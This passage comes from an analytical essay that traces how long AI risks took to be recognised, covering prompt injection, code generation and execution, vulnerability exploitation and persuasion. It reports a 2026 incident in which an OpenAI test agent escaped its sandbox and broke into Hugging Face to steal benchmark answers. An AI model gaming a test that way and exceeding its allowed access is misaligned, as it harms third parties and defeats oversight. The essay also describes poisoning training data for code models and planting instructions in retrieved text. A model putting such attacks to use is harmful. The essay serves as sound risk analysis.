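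This is probably the soundest advice available, but people want an assistant that can read a stranger's message and then check the calendar, find a file and reply. A strict version of the rule forbids most of that, so companies that sell such assistants have an obvious reason to interpret it loosely.

### The lags

| Risk | Stage and date | From *World of Bits* (August 2017) | From *WebGPT* (December 2021) |
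|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful side effects of the model's own actions | Named, December 2021 | 52 months | 0 months |
| A user's text overrides the developer's instructions | Reported privately to OpenAI, May 2022 | 57 months | 5 months |
| | Named and demonstrated in public, September 2022 | 61 months | 9 months |
| | Measured, November 2022 | 63 months | 11 months |
| Instructions planted in text that the model retrieves | Named, February 2023 | 66 months | 14 months |

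The *World of Bits* column makes the delay look longer than it was. The paper's agents worked on stored copies of websites, and they were not general-purpose language models that would follow any request they found on a page.

An attack through text typed by users needs no tools, only a model that can follow instructions in its prompt, so its lag is best measured from GPT-3's appearance in May 2020 rather than from either of the other starting dates. The lag is then 24 months to Preamble's private report and 28 months to public recognition. Outside developers had access to GPT-3 for most of that time, and the attack takes no technical skill, so this is a clearer case of slow recognition than any in the table.

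The 14 months for planted instructions are a fair measure of how long researchers took to see the problem, but they overstate how long the public was exposed to it. WebGPT was a research prototype, and Microsoft launched Bing Chat, the first widely used chatbot of this kind, on 7 February 2023, 16 days before Greshake and colleagues posted their paper.

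## How long did writing and running code take to be seen as a risk?

Writing code looks like the case in which the risk was recognized promptly. In July 2021, OpenAI published a paper on Codex, a language model that could write short programs from English descriptions. The same paper listed ways such a model could do harm. Counting from that paper, the lag is zero for most of the risks. It is less clear that OpenAI's researchers, or anyone else, correctly judged how large those risks were and how soon they would arrive.

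Writing code and running it are separate abilities. A model that only writes code produces text, which a programmer can read, correct or throw away. Running code is a form of tool use, and the code can change files or contact other computers before anyone has read it.

### From number puzzles to Codex

Computer scientists have tried to automate programming since the 1960s. Work with neural networks began modestly in November 2016 with *DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016), a system that worked out small programs from examples of their inputs and outputs. In one puzzle, the input is a list of twelve numbers and the output is −12, −20, −32, −36, −68. The solution is to keep the negative numbers, multiply them by four, sort them and reverse the order.

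The network did not write this program. It estimated which functions the program was likely to contain, using clues such as that every output was negative and divisible by four, and a conventional search then tried the likeliest functions first. Balog and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the search time is proportional to

*C*ᵀ

where *C* is the number of functions available and *T* is the number of steps in the program. With all 34 of the system's functions, a four-step program means about 1.3 million combinations. With only the ten likeliest, it means 10,000. The system could solve problems about as hard as the simplest ones on programming contest websites. Its programs could only manipulate whole numbers and lists of them, so there was little for anyone to fear.

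By 2020 programmers could install language models that completed lines of code as they typed, and OpenAI had noticed that GPT-3 could write simple programs without special training. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained GPT models further on 159 gigabytes of public Python code from GitHub. They tested the resulting Codex models on 164 new problems, each with checks that a correct program must pass. The largest model, with 12 billion weights, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and more than 70% with 100 attempts at each. GPT-3 solved none with one attempt.

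To estimate the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, Chen and colleagues generated *n* programs for a problem, counted the *c* correct ones, and calculated

pass@*k* = 1 − (ways to choose *k* of the *n* − *c* wrong programs) / (ways to choose *k* of all *n* programs)

If three of ten programs are correct, the chance that two picked at random include at least one correct program is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. The number of attempts matters for risk as well as for convenience, because people can often test code by running it. Someone who needs only one working program, for good or bad purposes, can discard the failures.

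A descendant of these models powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021, a month before the paper.

### What OpenAI published about the risks

Chen and colleagues included a hazard analysis, a method engineers normally use for systems such as aircraft, whose failure can kill people. It covered programmers trusting the model too much, biased code, lost jobs, cybercrime, energy use and copyright, among other things.

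In one experiment, Chen and colleagues gave Codex prompts containing several solved problems, sometimes with subtle bugs added to the solutions. Codex wrote worse code for the next problem after buggy solutions than after correct ones, and telling it to write correct code helped only a little. The gap grew with the size of the model. The researchers concluded that Codex could have done better but continued the pattern in the prompt, and they expected this kind of problem to get worse as models became more capable.

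They also tried to misuse Codex. It struggled to produce the text for some common attacks on websites and databases, but it easily wrote code that encrypts every file in a folder, a component of both ransomware and ordinary software. They judged that the current models did not "materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development". Codex was no better than rudimentary scanning tools at finding security flaws in existing code. They expected sufficiently capable models to excel at finding the flaws these tools miss, such as a rule that gives the wrong person access, because spotting those requires understanding what the software is for.

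The warning about running code appears in the paper's methods. The researchers had to run large numbers of generated programs to score them, which they wrote "poses a security risk" because generated programs are often wrong and some of the public code on GitHub is malicious. They ran the programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop a program from altering the host computer, gaining a permanent foothold there, reaching sensitive resources or sending data out. A firewall blocked every network connection the experiment did not need. These were precautions against faulty code and malicious code written by people, and the passage does not discuss a model that would try to escape the sandbox.

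### Insecure suggestions

A year before Codex, Schuster, Song and colleagues showed in *You Autocomplete Me* (2020) that an attacker could corrupt a code-completion model through its training data. The model learns from public code, so the attacker publishes files that always make an insecure choice. For example, they might always use ECB, an encryption mode that reveals which blocks of data are identical. In one test on a model based on GPT-2, the attack raised the chance that ECB was the top suggestion from 0% to 100%. An attack aimed at a single software project raised it to 73% for that project and barely affected others, which would make the tampering hard to notice. Developers often choose training data by popularity, and about 600 stars from GitHub users were enough to put a project among the 5,000 most popular in Python. Schuster and colleagues found existing defences largely ineffective.

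Chen and colleagues found that Codex frequently chose clearly insecure settings when asked to set up encryption, even without an attacker's influence, and that larger models did not consistently do better. They tested only one type of weakness and suggested a larger study of common ones.

That study came out a month later, in August 2021. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, gave Copilot 89 unfinished programs, most of them based on a standard list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. They collected up to 25 completions for each and checked the 1,689 programs with a scanning tool or by hand. About 40% were vulnerable, as were 39% of the suggestions that Copilot ranked first, which a beginner is most likely to accept.

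The 40% is the share of programs that were insecure in situations Pearce and colleagues chose because a careless programmer could easily go wrong in them, but people often quote it as the share of all Copilot's code that is insecure. On the other hand, they checked each program only for the weakness that the situation was designed to expose, so some of the other 60% may have had different flaws. They also had no comparison with human programmers, so it is hard to say whether Copilot made software less safe.

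A test with database code did produce a result close to OpenAI's with the planted bugs. The security of the existing code seemed to be the best predictor of whether Copilot's addition would be secure. Old code can also lead the model to protect passwords with methods that experts once recommended and now consider unsafe.

*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) later repeated part of the work of Pearce and colleagues, and *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review, reports that newer versions of Copilot had improved but still produced insecure code. The review cites a study of code that Copilot had written for projects on GitHub, in which 24.5% of the JavaScript samples had security problems. This is probably a better guide to ordinary use than the 40% figure, because the samples were not selected for their security risk.

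### Putting a grade on each hazard

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, July 2022) describes the method behind OpenAI's analysis more fully. The method grades each hazard by severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and by probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The combined grade determines what a company should do.

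The risk that Copilot would continue a programmer's buggy code with further defects was rated 2B, meaning critical and probable. Under the framework, a 2B risk is unacceptable, and operations must stop and the problem be fixed immediately. With controls such as security scanners and clear documentation, the rating fell to 2C, which is still undesirable and requires a decision from senior management. By the time of this assessment, Copilot had been in use for a year.

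Khlaaf and colleagues graded the risk of someone using Codex to help build a weapon or an aerospace system as 1E, meaning catastrophic but improbable, which is acceptable after a management review. They rated it improbable (E) because of what Codex could do at the time. It could handle two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four, and it never produced a correct program in tests that required several processes to coordinate. They recognised that such a grade would go out of date and recommended testing the model's abilities continuously. Their framework doesn't include an estimate of how quickly an E might become a D or a C, the more probable grades.

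### Letting the model run its own code

Researchers ran Codex's programs only to score them. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, November 2022) made running code part of how a model solves a problem. Models that reason in writing often plan correctly and then get the arithmetic wrong, so in *PAL* the model writes its reasoning as a Python program and the computer calculates the result. On a set of school maths problems, Codex using this method scored 15 percentage points higher than Google's much larger PaLM using an ordinary chain of thought.

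In 2023 OpenAI added a code interpreter to ChatGPT. It ran the model's Python in a closed environment, so the 2021 precaution carried over into the product. Coding agents came next. They edit a software project's files, run the tests, read the errors and try again, and a person may check only the finished work. They often have access to a real computer and the internet, which also exposes them to prompt injection.

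According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models in late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of the institute's software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed over 40%. *RedCode*, a benchmark for the risks of agents that generate and run code, appeared in November 2024. This was 24 months after *PAL* and 40 months after OpenAI's warning, though for much of that time few models could do enough unsupervised to make such a test worthwhile.

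### Finding and exploiting flaws

Models that can code can help both defenders and attackers find security flaws. Chen and colleagues named the danger in July 2021 and tested for it once, when the models were too weak for it to matter. Regular government testing began in November 2023, when the UK's institute started to evaluate leading models, including their cyber skills.

The first striking demonstrations came in 2024. In April, Richard Fang and colleagues reported that an agent built on GPT-4 could exploit 13 of 15 known flaws when given their public descriptions, but only one without the descriptions. This suggested that models were better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. In November, Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program.

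| UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level tasks completed | just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (2025) |
| Length of task that models could complete, in human working time | under 10 minutes (early 2023) | over an hour (mid-2025) |
| Hardest level at which models had any success | apprentice (2023) | expert, with 10 or more years' experience (2025) |

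The institute estimates that the length of these tasks doubles at least every eight months or so. At that rate, it grows eightfold in two years. A probability grade like the ones Khlaaf and colleagues assigned could therefore be badly out of date before a company has completed two more annual reviews.

A harder test, ExploitGym, followed on 11 May 2026 from researchers at four universities and institutes. Its 898 tasks are based on real flaws in popular software, including the core of the Linux operating system. In each task, an agent receives a reported flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. Willison (2026) quotes the results in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 tasks (17%), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 120 (13%) and GPT-5.4 in 54. Every other combination of model and agent software succeeded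 in fewer than 15. Someone testing a slightly older model could therefore easily have underestimated the newest ones.

### The breach of July 2026

Two months later, an AI agent attacked a company without anyone telling it to. On 16 July, *Hugging Face's Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an intruder had entered part of the company's internal systems. Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The company described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system that had conducted the whole operation, but did not know which model the agent used. The agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had altered the public models or datasets. The company said it had investigated the attack largely with AI of its own.

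OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. It had been running a cybersecurity test, apparently ExploitGym, on a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Willison writes that the agent broke out of OpenAI's sandbox and into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. It carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

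*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, who disagrees with the many headlines that said the agent had gone rogue. He says it did what it was asked to do and cheated. Woodward is right that the episode is no evidence of malice or rebellion. But the distinction makes little practical difference to the company whose systems the agent entered, and an agent that breaks into other people's computers to score well on a test is hard to contain whatever its motive.

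Hugging Face published a 23-page report on the breach in late July, alongside a short update from OpenAI, which promised more after an internal review (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had published its own report by 27 August, when *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) covered it.

### Was the lag really short?

| Risk | Stage and date | From *DeepCoder* (November 2016) | From Codex (July 2021) |
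|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers corrupt the training code | Named and demonstrated, July 2020 | 44 months | −12 months |
| The model suggests insecure code | Named, July 2021 | 56 months | 0 months |
| | Measured, August 2021 | 57 months | 1 month |
| Running the model's code harms a computer or network | Named, July 2021 | 56 months | 0 months |
| | Measured, November 2024 | 96 months | 40 months |
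| The model finds or exploits software flaws | Named, July 2021 | 56 months | 0 months |
| | Measured, November 2023 | 84 months | 28 months |
| | Demonstrated, April 2024 | 89 months | 33 months |

The last column is the fairer measure, because a system that rearranges lists of numbers gave nobody a reason to worry about cybercrime. For running code, *PAL* is the better starting point. The lag to the named stage is then minus 16 months, meaning the risk was named 16 months before *PAL* appeared.

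The zeros, however, are weak evidence that OpenAI recognized the risk quickly, because it decided when to publish both the ability and the warning. Publishing them in one document makes the lag zero however long its staff took to see the danger. OpenAI had collected the training data for Codex in May 2020, so its researchers probably knew about the ability well before the public did. GPT-3 could already write simple programs that month, and counting from then adds 14 months to every figure in the column. Even so, publishing the two together gave outsiders something specific to check, and Pearce and colleagues did so in only a month.

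OpenAI's estimates for Codex itself have proved fairly accurate. Outside researchers confirmed that insecure code was common, and the low rating for cybercrime fits the institute's finding that much newer models still failed nearly nine in ten apprentice-level tasks in early 2024. OpenAI's forecasts for later models, including that more capable ones would be better at finding flaws, were right about the direction but gave no dates, so security teams could not use them to work out when to be ready.

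The researchers' analysis in that paper concentrated on criminals, careless programmers and faulty code. They also did not foresee that the first widely reported breach of this kind, in July 2026, would come from a developer's own safety test, in which safeguards had been lowered on purpose. OpenAI's WebGPT paper came closer in December 2021, when it warned that a model might exploit its web access even during training.

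The breach came five years after the warning about running generated code, and OpenAI had used a sandbox from the beginning. In the earlier inequality, *L* was zero and *D* was about 60 months, which should have left ample time to prepare. Recognising the risk sooner would not have helped, because the sandbox had to keep improving as fast as the models inside it and had not done so by July 2026.

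## Was persuasion recognised as a risk before models could do it?

Some warnings about persuasion came before models could do it, whereas OpenAI published the ability to write code and the warning about it in one document. People worried about machine-made propaganda before any language model could write a believable news story, and researchers then needed several years of experiments to find out whether such text changes anyone's mind. By most measures the lag is therefore negative, and its size depends on whether persuasion means writing propaganda that reads well, measurably changing people's attitudes, or shifting opinion across a society.

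### Persuasive machines before language models

In the 1990s B. J. Fogg, a psychologist at Stanford University, began studying computers designed to change what people think or do. His book *Persuasive Technology* (2003) lists advantages a computer has over a human persuader, including that it can keep asking indefinitely, draw on huge volumes of data and be copied easily. Ethical warnings also came early. In 1999 Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander proposed that designers should never try to persuade people of anything the designers themselves would not agree to be persuaded of. But people wrote the messages in the systems of that time, so these warnings are too general to count as recognising the risk of a model that composes its own arguments.

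IBM's Project Debater composed its own arguments from a large collection of articles. On 11 February 2019 it argued for preschool subsidies against Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, and support for its side fell from 79% of the audience to 62%. Such high initial support left more room for losses than gains, but the result gave no reason to consider the system a dangerous persuader.

That July, Xuewei Wang and colleagues published "Persuasion for Good", a step towards a chatbot that raises money for charity. They collected 1,017 conversations in which one online worker tried to persuade another to give to Save the Children, and trained a program to recognise the persuaders' strategies, but not to persuade anyone itself.

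### The warnings

OpenAI announced GPT-2 three days after the IBM debate. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing as possible malicious uses. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, and released a much smaller one. About half of the full model's samples on familiar topics were reasonable, but it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

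OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, to give people time to study each one before the next. It also urged governments to consider monitoring how AI capabilities progress and spread. *GPT-2 1.5B release* accompanied the full model in November 2019 and reported what OpenAI had learned in nine months. Readers in a survey by Cornell University researchers gave text from the three largest versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The small increase between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Terrorism researchers had got GPT-2 to imitate extremist propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

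Many AI researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 for publicity, and in August two graduate students announced their own copy of the full model. The critics were probably right about GPT-2 itself. But OpenAI also meant the staged release as a rehearsal for more dangerous models, and GPT-2's harmlessness is weak evidence about whether a rehearsal was worthwhile.

The 2019 warning was mostly that a model would make fake content cheaper to produce, whether or not the content was more persuasive. *Persuasion Tools*, a November 2020 forum post by the AI safety researcher Kokotajlo, went further. It pointed out that many methods of persuasion need more data and time to perfect than any person has, whereas an AI system could refine them over millions of conversations. Companies or political movements might train chatbots to promote an ideology, and some people would use such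 tools on themselves to strengthen beliefs they already held. Kokotajlo expected slow progress and improving defences, but feared that even a modest effect would make societies worse at solving problems and more prone to conflict.

The most detailed early study was *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published on 19 May 2021 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 excelled at writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, and needed little help. Axios covered the study the same day in *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI*.

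For the persuasion task, the researchers used GPT-3 to write short messages, chose the best themselves and showed them to survey respondents. After respondents read five messages against sanctions on China, the share who opposed sanctions doubled. This is early evidence that a model's text could change opinions, although the result depended on the researchers' selection as well as GPT-3's writing.

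Expert discussion was sometimes slow to reach print. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) resulted from a workshop in October 2021 but appeared 15 months later, after the release of ChatGPT.

### From believable text to changed minds

The first experiments showed that believable text need not persuade. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reports three survey experiments comparing an original news story with stories written by GPT-2 models of different sizes. Readers were largely unable to tell the machine's stories from human ones, but reading them did little to change anyone's views on foreign policy. Kreps and colleagues first posted the paper in February 2020, a year after OpenAI's warning. The best evidence at that point was that OpenAI had been right about the quality of the text,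 but that the text had little effect on opinion.

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message and rated it again. The message was an argument by a model, an argument by an ordinary person or a neutral text on a topic such as the history of skiing. Compared with the neutral text, the model's messages raised support by 3.6 points for a smoking ban and 1.8 for a ban on assault weapons. Messages by people raised it by 3.4 and 2.4, so neither source was clearly better. These effects are small but typical of political messages, and the researchers had not selected the model's best messages. The clearest date for the first measured change in attitudes is February 2023, when the preprint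 appeared.

Conversation came next. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. In some debates the opponent also received the participant's age, gender, education, politics and similar details. With those details, GPT-4 raised the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more by 81% compared with a human opponent who lacked them. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 did better 64% of the time:

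1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

People often cited this result as proof that personal data makes AI more persuasive. In September 2026, however, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The difference between GPT-4 with personal details and GPT-4 without them is not statistically significant (*P* = 0.07, not 0.04 as first reported). The study still shows that GPT-4 with the details beat human opponents, but not that the details were the reason.

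Other evidence on personalisation is mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that messages ChatGPT matched to people's personality or politics influenced them. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

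In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued with each of 2,190 participants, a number reported by Nieman Lab, against a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief in that theory fell by 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. A data archive that Costello and colleagues later deposited for a correction also gives a figure of about 20%. The experiment is encouraging for efforts to correct falsehoods, but it also shows that a short conversation can change beliefs that many psychologists had thought almost immovable.

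### What makes a model persuasive

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), investigated what makes conversational AI persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which was instructed to argue for a particular position. The researchers measured participants' agreement with that position on a 100-point scale and compared it with that of people who had no persuasive conversation.

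Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Ten times more training computation added about 1.6 points to the effect, less than the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training. Personal information added 0.4 points. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect from 8.3 points with a basic instruction to 10.6. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than the basic instruction.

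Hackenburg and colleagues also built something close to what Kokotajlo had feared. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then used it to pick each reply from at least 12 candidates. This raised the persuasiveness of open models by 2.3 points, but that of the leading commercial models by only 0.6. With this method, an open model small enough to run on a laptop was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

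Training results still vary between studies. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found that training a model on persuasive examples increased its persuasive effect (0.30 standard deviations), while further training on preferences added nothing. Hackenburg's group had found no significant gain from training models to copy persuasive examples. The newer experiment was much smaller and was not preregistered.

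### Models against expert persuaders

The newest trials compare models with professional persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. Three measured how much a text conversation changed people's views on British policy issues, compared with a friendly chat about something else.

| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift (points out of 100) |
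|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | none | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | issues seven days ahead | 6.9 |
| Top online workers from a persuasion tournament | about 3 hours' practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | about 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching on the AI | about 16 hours' paid preparation | 9.7 |
| Leading AI models | an instruction to provide information | about 13 |

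None of the 275 individual persuaders did better than the AI average. The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell which persuaders were making things up.

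In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. Wang and colleagues had collected human conversations for a chatbot that would solicit donations seven years earlier.

However, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new decision to donate. Participants were also volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes in conversation, which most voters would not do for a stranger's campaign.

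*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four leading models from 2025 with 12,988 participants. The models were more persuasive than short videos of a human advocate, but the comparison was uneven because the models held conversations while the videos lasted under a minute. None of the models ever refused the persuasion task.

### The sign of the lag

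| Meaning of persuasion | First appearance | Risk named | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda that reads like human writing | GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenAI, February 2019 | 0 months |
| Changing attitudes, with people choosing the text | CSET, May 2021 | Kokotajlo, November 2020 | −6 months |
| Changing attitudes with unselected text | Bai and colleagues, February 2023 | Kokotajlo, November 2020 | −27 months |
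| Persuading better than human experts | Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026 | Kokotajlo, November 2020 | −67 months |
| Shifting opinion across a society | not shown by December 2026 | OpenAI, February 2019 | −94 months or lower, if it happens |

The zero in the first row has the same weakness as the zeros for Codex, since OpenAI again chose both dates. In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 26 researchers, predicted automated, highly personalised disinformation campaigns. Using this outside warning as the date of recognition gives a lag of minus 12 months.

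The last row has no proper value because no model-run campaign has yet shifted a society's opinion. If one does, the warning will have come at least 94 months early. But if that never happens, the warning was a false alarm, and a negative number that grew every month would wrongly suggest increasing foresight.

The middle rows are the most informative because they compare a warning about AI changing people's minds with evidence that it did. However, the gaps they show also depend on when someone ran the experiment. GPT-3 was available to some researchers from mid-2020 and might have passed Bai and colleagues' test then, in which case Kokotajlo's warning came slightly after the ability appeared rather than two years before.

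### How developers have governed it

OpenAI's staged release was itself a policy, so in one sense the company governed the risk on the day it named it. A formal policy followed in December 2023, when OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which set out how it would test models for severe dangers before release. The framework tracked four categories of risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, and models acting autonomously. In 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion. Overall, the model's articles were no more persuasive than those by professional writers, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons.

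In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories. The revised framework focuses on severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that dropping the category was a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming.

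OpenAI's reasoning is coherent, because the harm from persuasion usually builds up across many people and is hard to express in deaths or dollars. But OpenAI's other means of managing that harm apply mostly after release and to its own customers, so they don't cover a small open model that someone has trained for persuasion on a laptop. By dropping the category, OpenAI also ended its commitment to measure persuasive ability before each release, about a year before the experiments in which models beat experts.

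Other organisations did the opposite in 2025. The EU's code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most capable models must assess, and in September Google DeepMind added it to its safety framework. In China, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI have tested models' ability to shift people's opinions on nine controversial topics. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that more capable models were generally more persuasive, while weaker ones sometimes hardened people's original views.

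### What real campaigns have done

Propagandists now use language models routinely, though rarely in the way the experiments do. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by locals who did not know whom they worked for. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

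In both cases the model supplied text, and the operators depended on institutions, fake identities and willing publishers to get it read. CSET had expected this in 2021, when it advised defenders to target fake accounts and other infrastructure instead of trying to identify each text's author. OpenAI's account covers only campaigns it caught on its own service, so it would not include a well-hidden one that used an open model.

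PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* describes a study that compared a propaganda site's articles from before and after it started using AI. The site's range of topics nearly doubled. When 880 American adults read its articles about the war in Ukraine, the later ones were about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. AI helped the propagandists produce more material of the same quality, much as OpenAI had warned in 2019.

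Ordinary use of chatbots looks less alarming so far. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that 13% of eligible British voters used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In its experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot held almost the same beliefs afterwards, true and false, as people who searched the internet. Those chatbots had not been told to persuade anyone, so the result does not contradict the trials in which chatbots were told to do so.

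### Right, premature or aimed at the wrong mechanism?

The warning about cheap propaganda was right, though premature for GPT-2. Evidence has given less support to the widespread fear of personalised messages, at least for the simple personal details that researchers have tested. Few early warnings mentioned the rapid supply of factual-sounding claims in conversation, which now looks like the main mechanism of persuasion, though Fogg's remarks about data and scale came surprisingly close to describing it.

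Some warnings also assumed that propagandists mainly want to change minds. Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* points out that the Russian Internet Research Agency, which spread misinformation around the 2016 American election, was trying to entrench attitudes. An experiment that measures how far people move towards the other side would miss even a successful campaign of that kind. Kokotajlo's worry about people using persuasive tools on themselves does not depend on conversion either, but the large trials have not tested it.

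Whether the warning about whole societies comes true probably depends more on reach than on skill:

lasting effect = people reached × average shift × share of the shift that lasts

If a campaign gets 10,000 people to talk to a model for 15 minutes, and each is still 1.9 points closer to the campaign's position months later, the total shift is 19,000 points. A dull message that leaves a lasting shift of only 0.1 points in each of a million people produces a total of 100,000. Few campaigns could get a million strangers to sit through a long political conversation, but the companies that run popular chatbots already have hundreds of millions of people talking to their models every week, some of them about politics.

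## Which early signals were visible, and why were they missed?

People had named seven of the fifteen risks in the table, including those of persuasion, by the time the abilities behind them appeared. The other eight went unnamed for 14 to 56 months after the ability appeared, though for most of them a public signal existed from the start.

Lags are in months, in brackets, from the start date that best fits each risk. A dash marks a stage without an established date.

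| Ability and first appearance | Risk | Named | Demonstrated | Measured | Governed | Where the first signal appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning, recurrent networks, Nov 2016 | Learner with its own aim | Jun 2019 (31) | not yet | – | – | Reinforcement-learning papers |
| In-context learning, language models, Feb 2019 | Steering a model towards extremist propaganda | Sep 2020 (19) | Sep 2020 (19) | – | – | Results in the GPT-2 paper |
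| | Undoing safety training | by Oct 2023 (56) | Oct 2023 (56) | – | – | Results in the GPT-2 paper |
| Chain of thought, Jul 2020 | Written reasoning is not the real cause of the answer | Aug 2022 (25) | May 2023 (34) | Jul 2023 (36) | – | Hobbyist forums |
| | Models become more capable of harm | by Dec 2023 (41) | – | Sep 2024 (50) | – | Hobbyist forums |
| | People can no longer read the reasoning | Oct 2023 (39) | – | Dec 2025 (65) | Jul 2025 (60) | Results in an Anthropic paper |
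| Following instructions in a prompt, May 2020 | A user's text overrides the developer's | Sep 2022 (28) | Sep 2022 (28) | Nov 2022 (30) | – | Twitter, after a private report |
| Tool use, Dec 2021 | Harmful side effects | Dec 2021 (0) | – | – | – | Risk section of the WebGPT paper |
| | Instructions planted in retrieved text | Feb 2023 (14) | Mar 2023 or later (15+) | – | – | Results in the WebGPT paper |
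| Writing code, Jul 2021 | Attackers corrupt the training code | Jul 2020 (−12) | Jul 2020 (−12) | – | – | Security research paper |
| | Insecure suggestions | Jul 2021 (0) | Jul 2021 (0) | Aug 2021 (1) | – | Hazard analysis in the Codex paper |
| | Finding or exploiting software flaws | Jul 2021 (0) | Apr 2024 (33) | Nov 2023 (28) | by Dec 2023 (29) | Hazard analysis in the Codex paper |
| Running code, Nov 2022 | Harm to a computer or network | Jul 2021 (−16) | – | Nov 2024 (24) | – | Methods section of the Codex paper |
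| Believable text, Feb 2019 | Cheap propaganda | Feb 2019 (0) | by Nov 2019 (9) | – | Feb 2019 (0) | OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 |
| Changing attitudes, Feb 2023 | Mass persuasion | Nov 2020 (−27) | Feb 2023 (0) | 2024 (11 to 22) | Dec 2023 (10) | AI safety forum |

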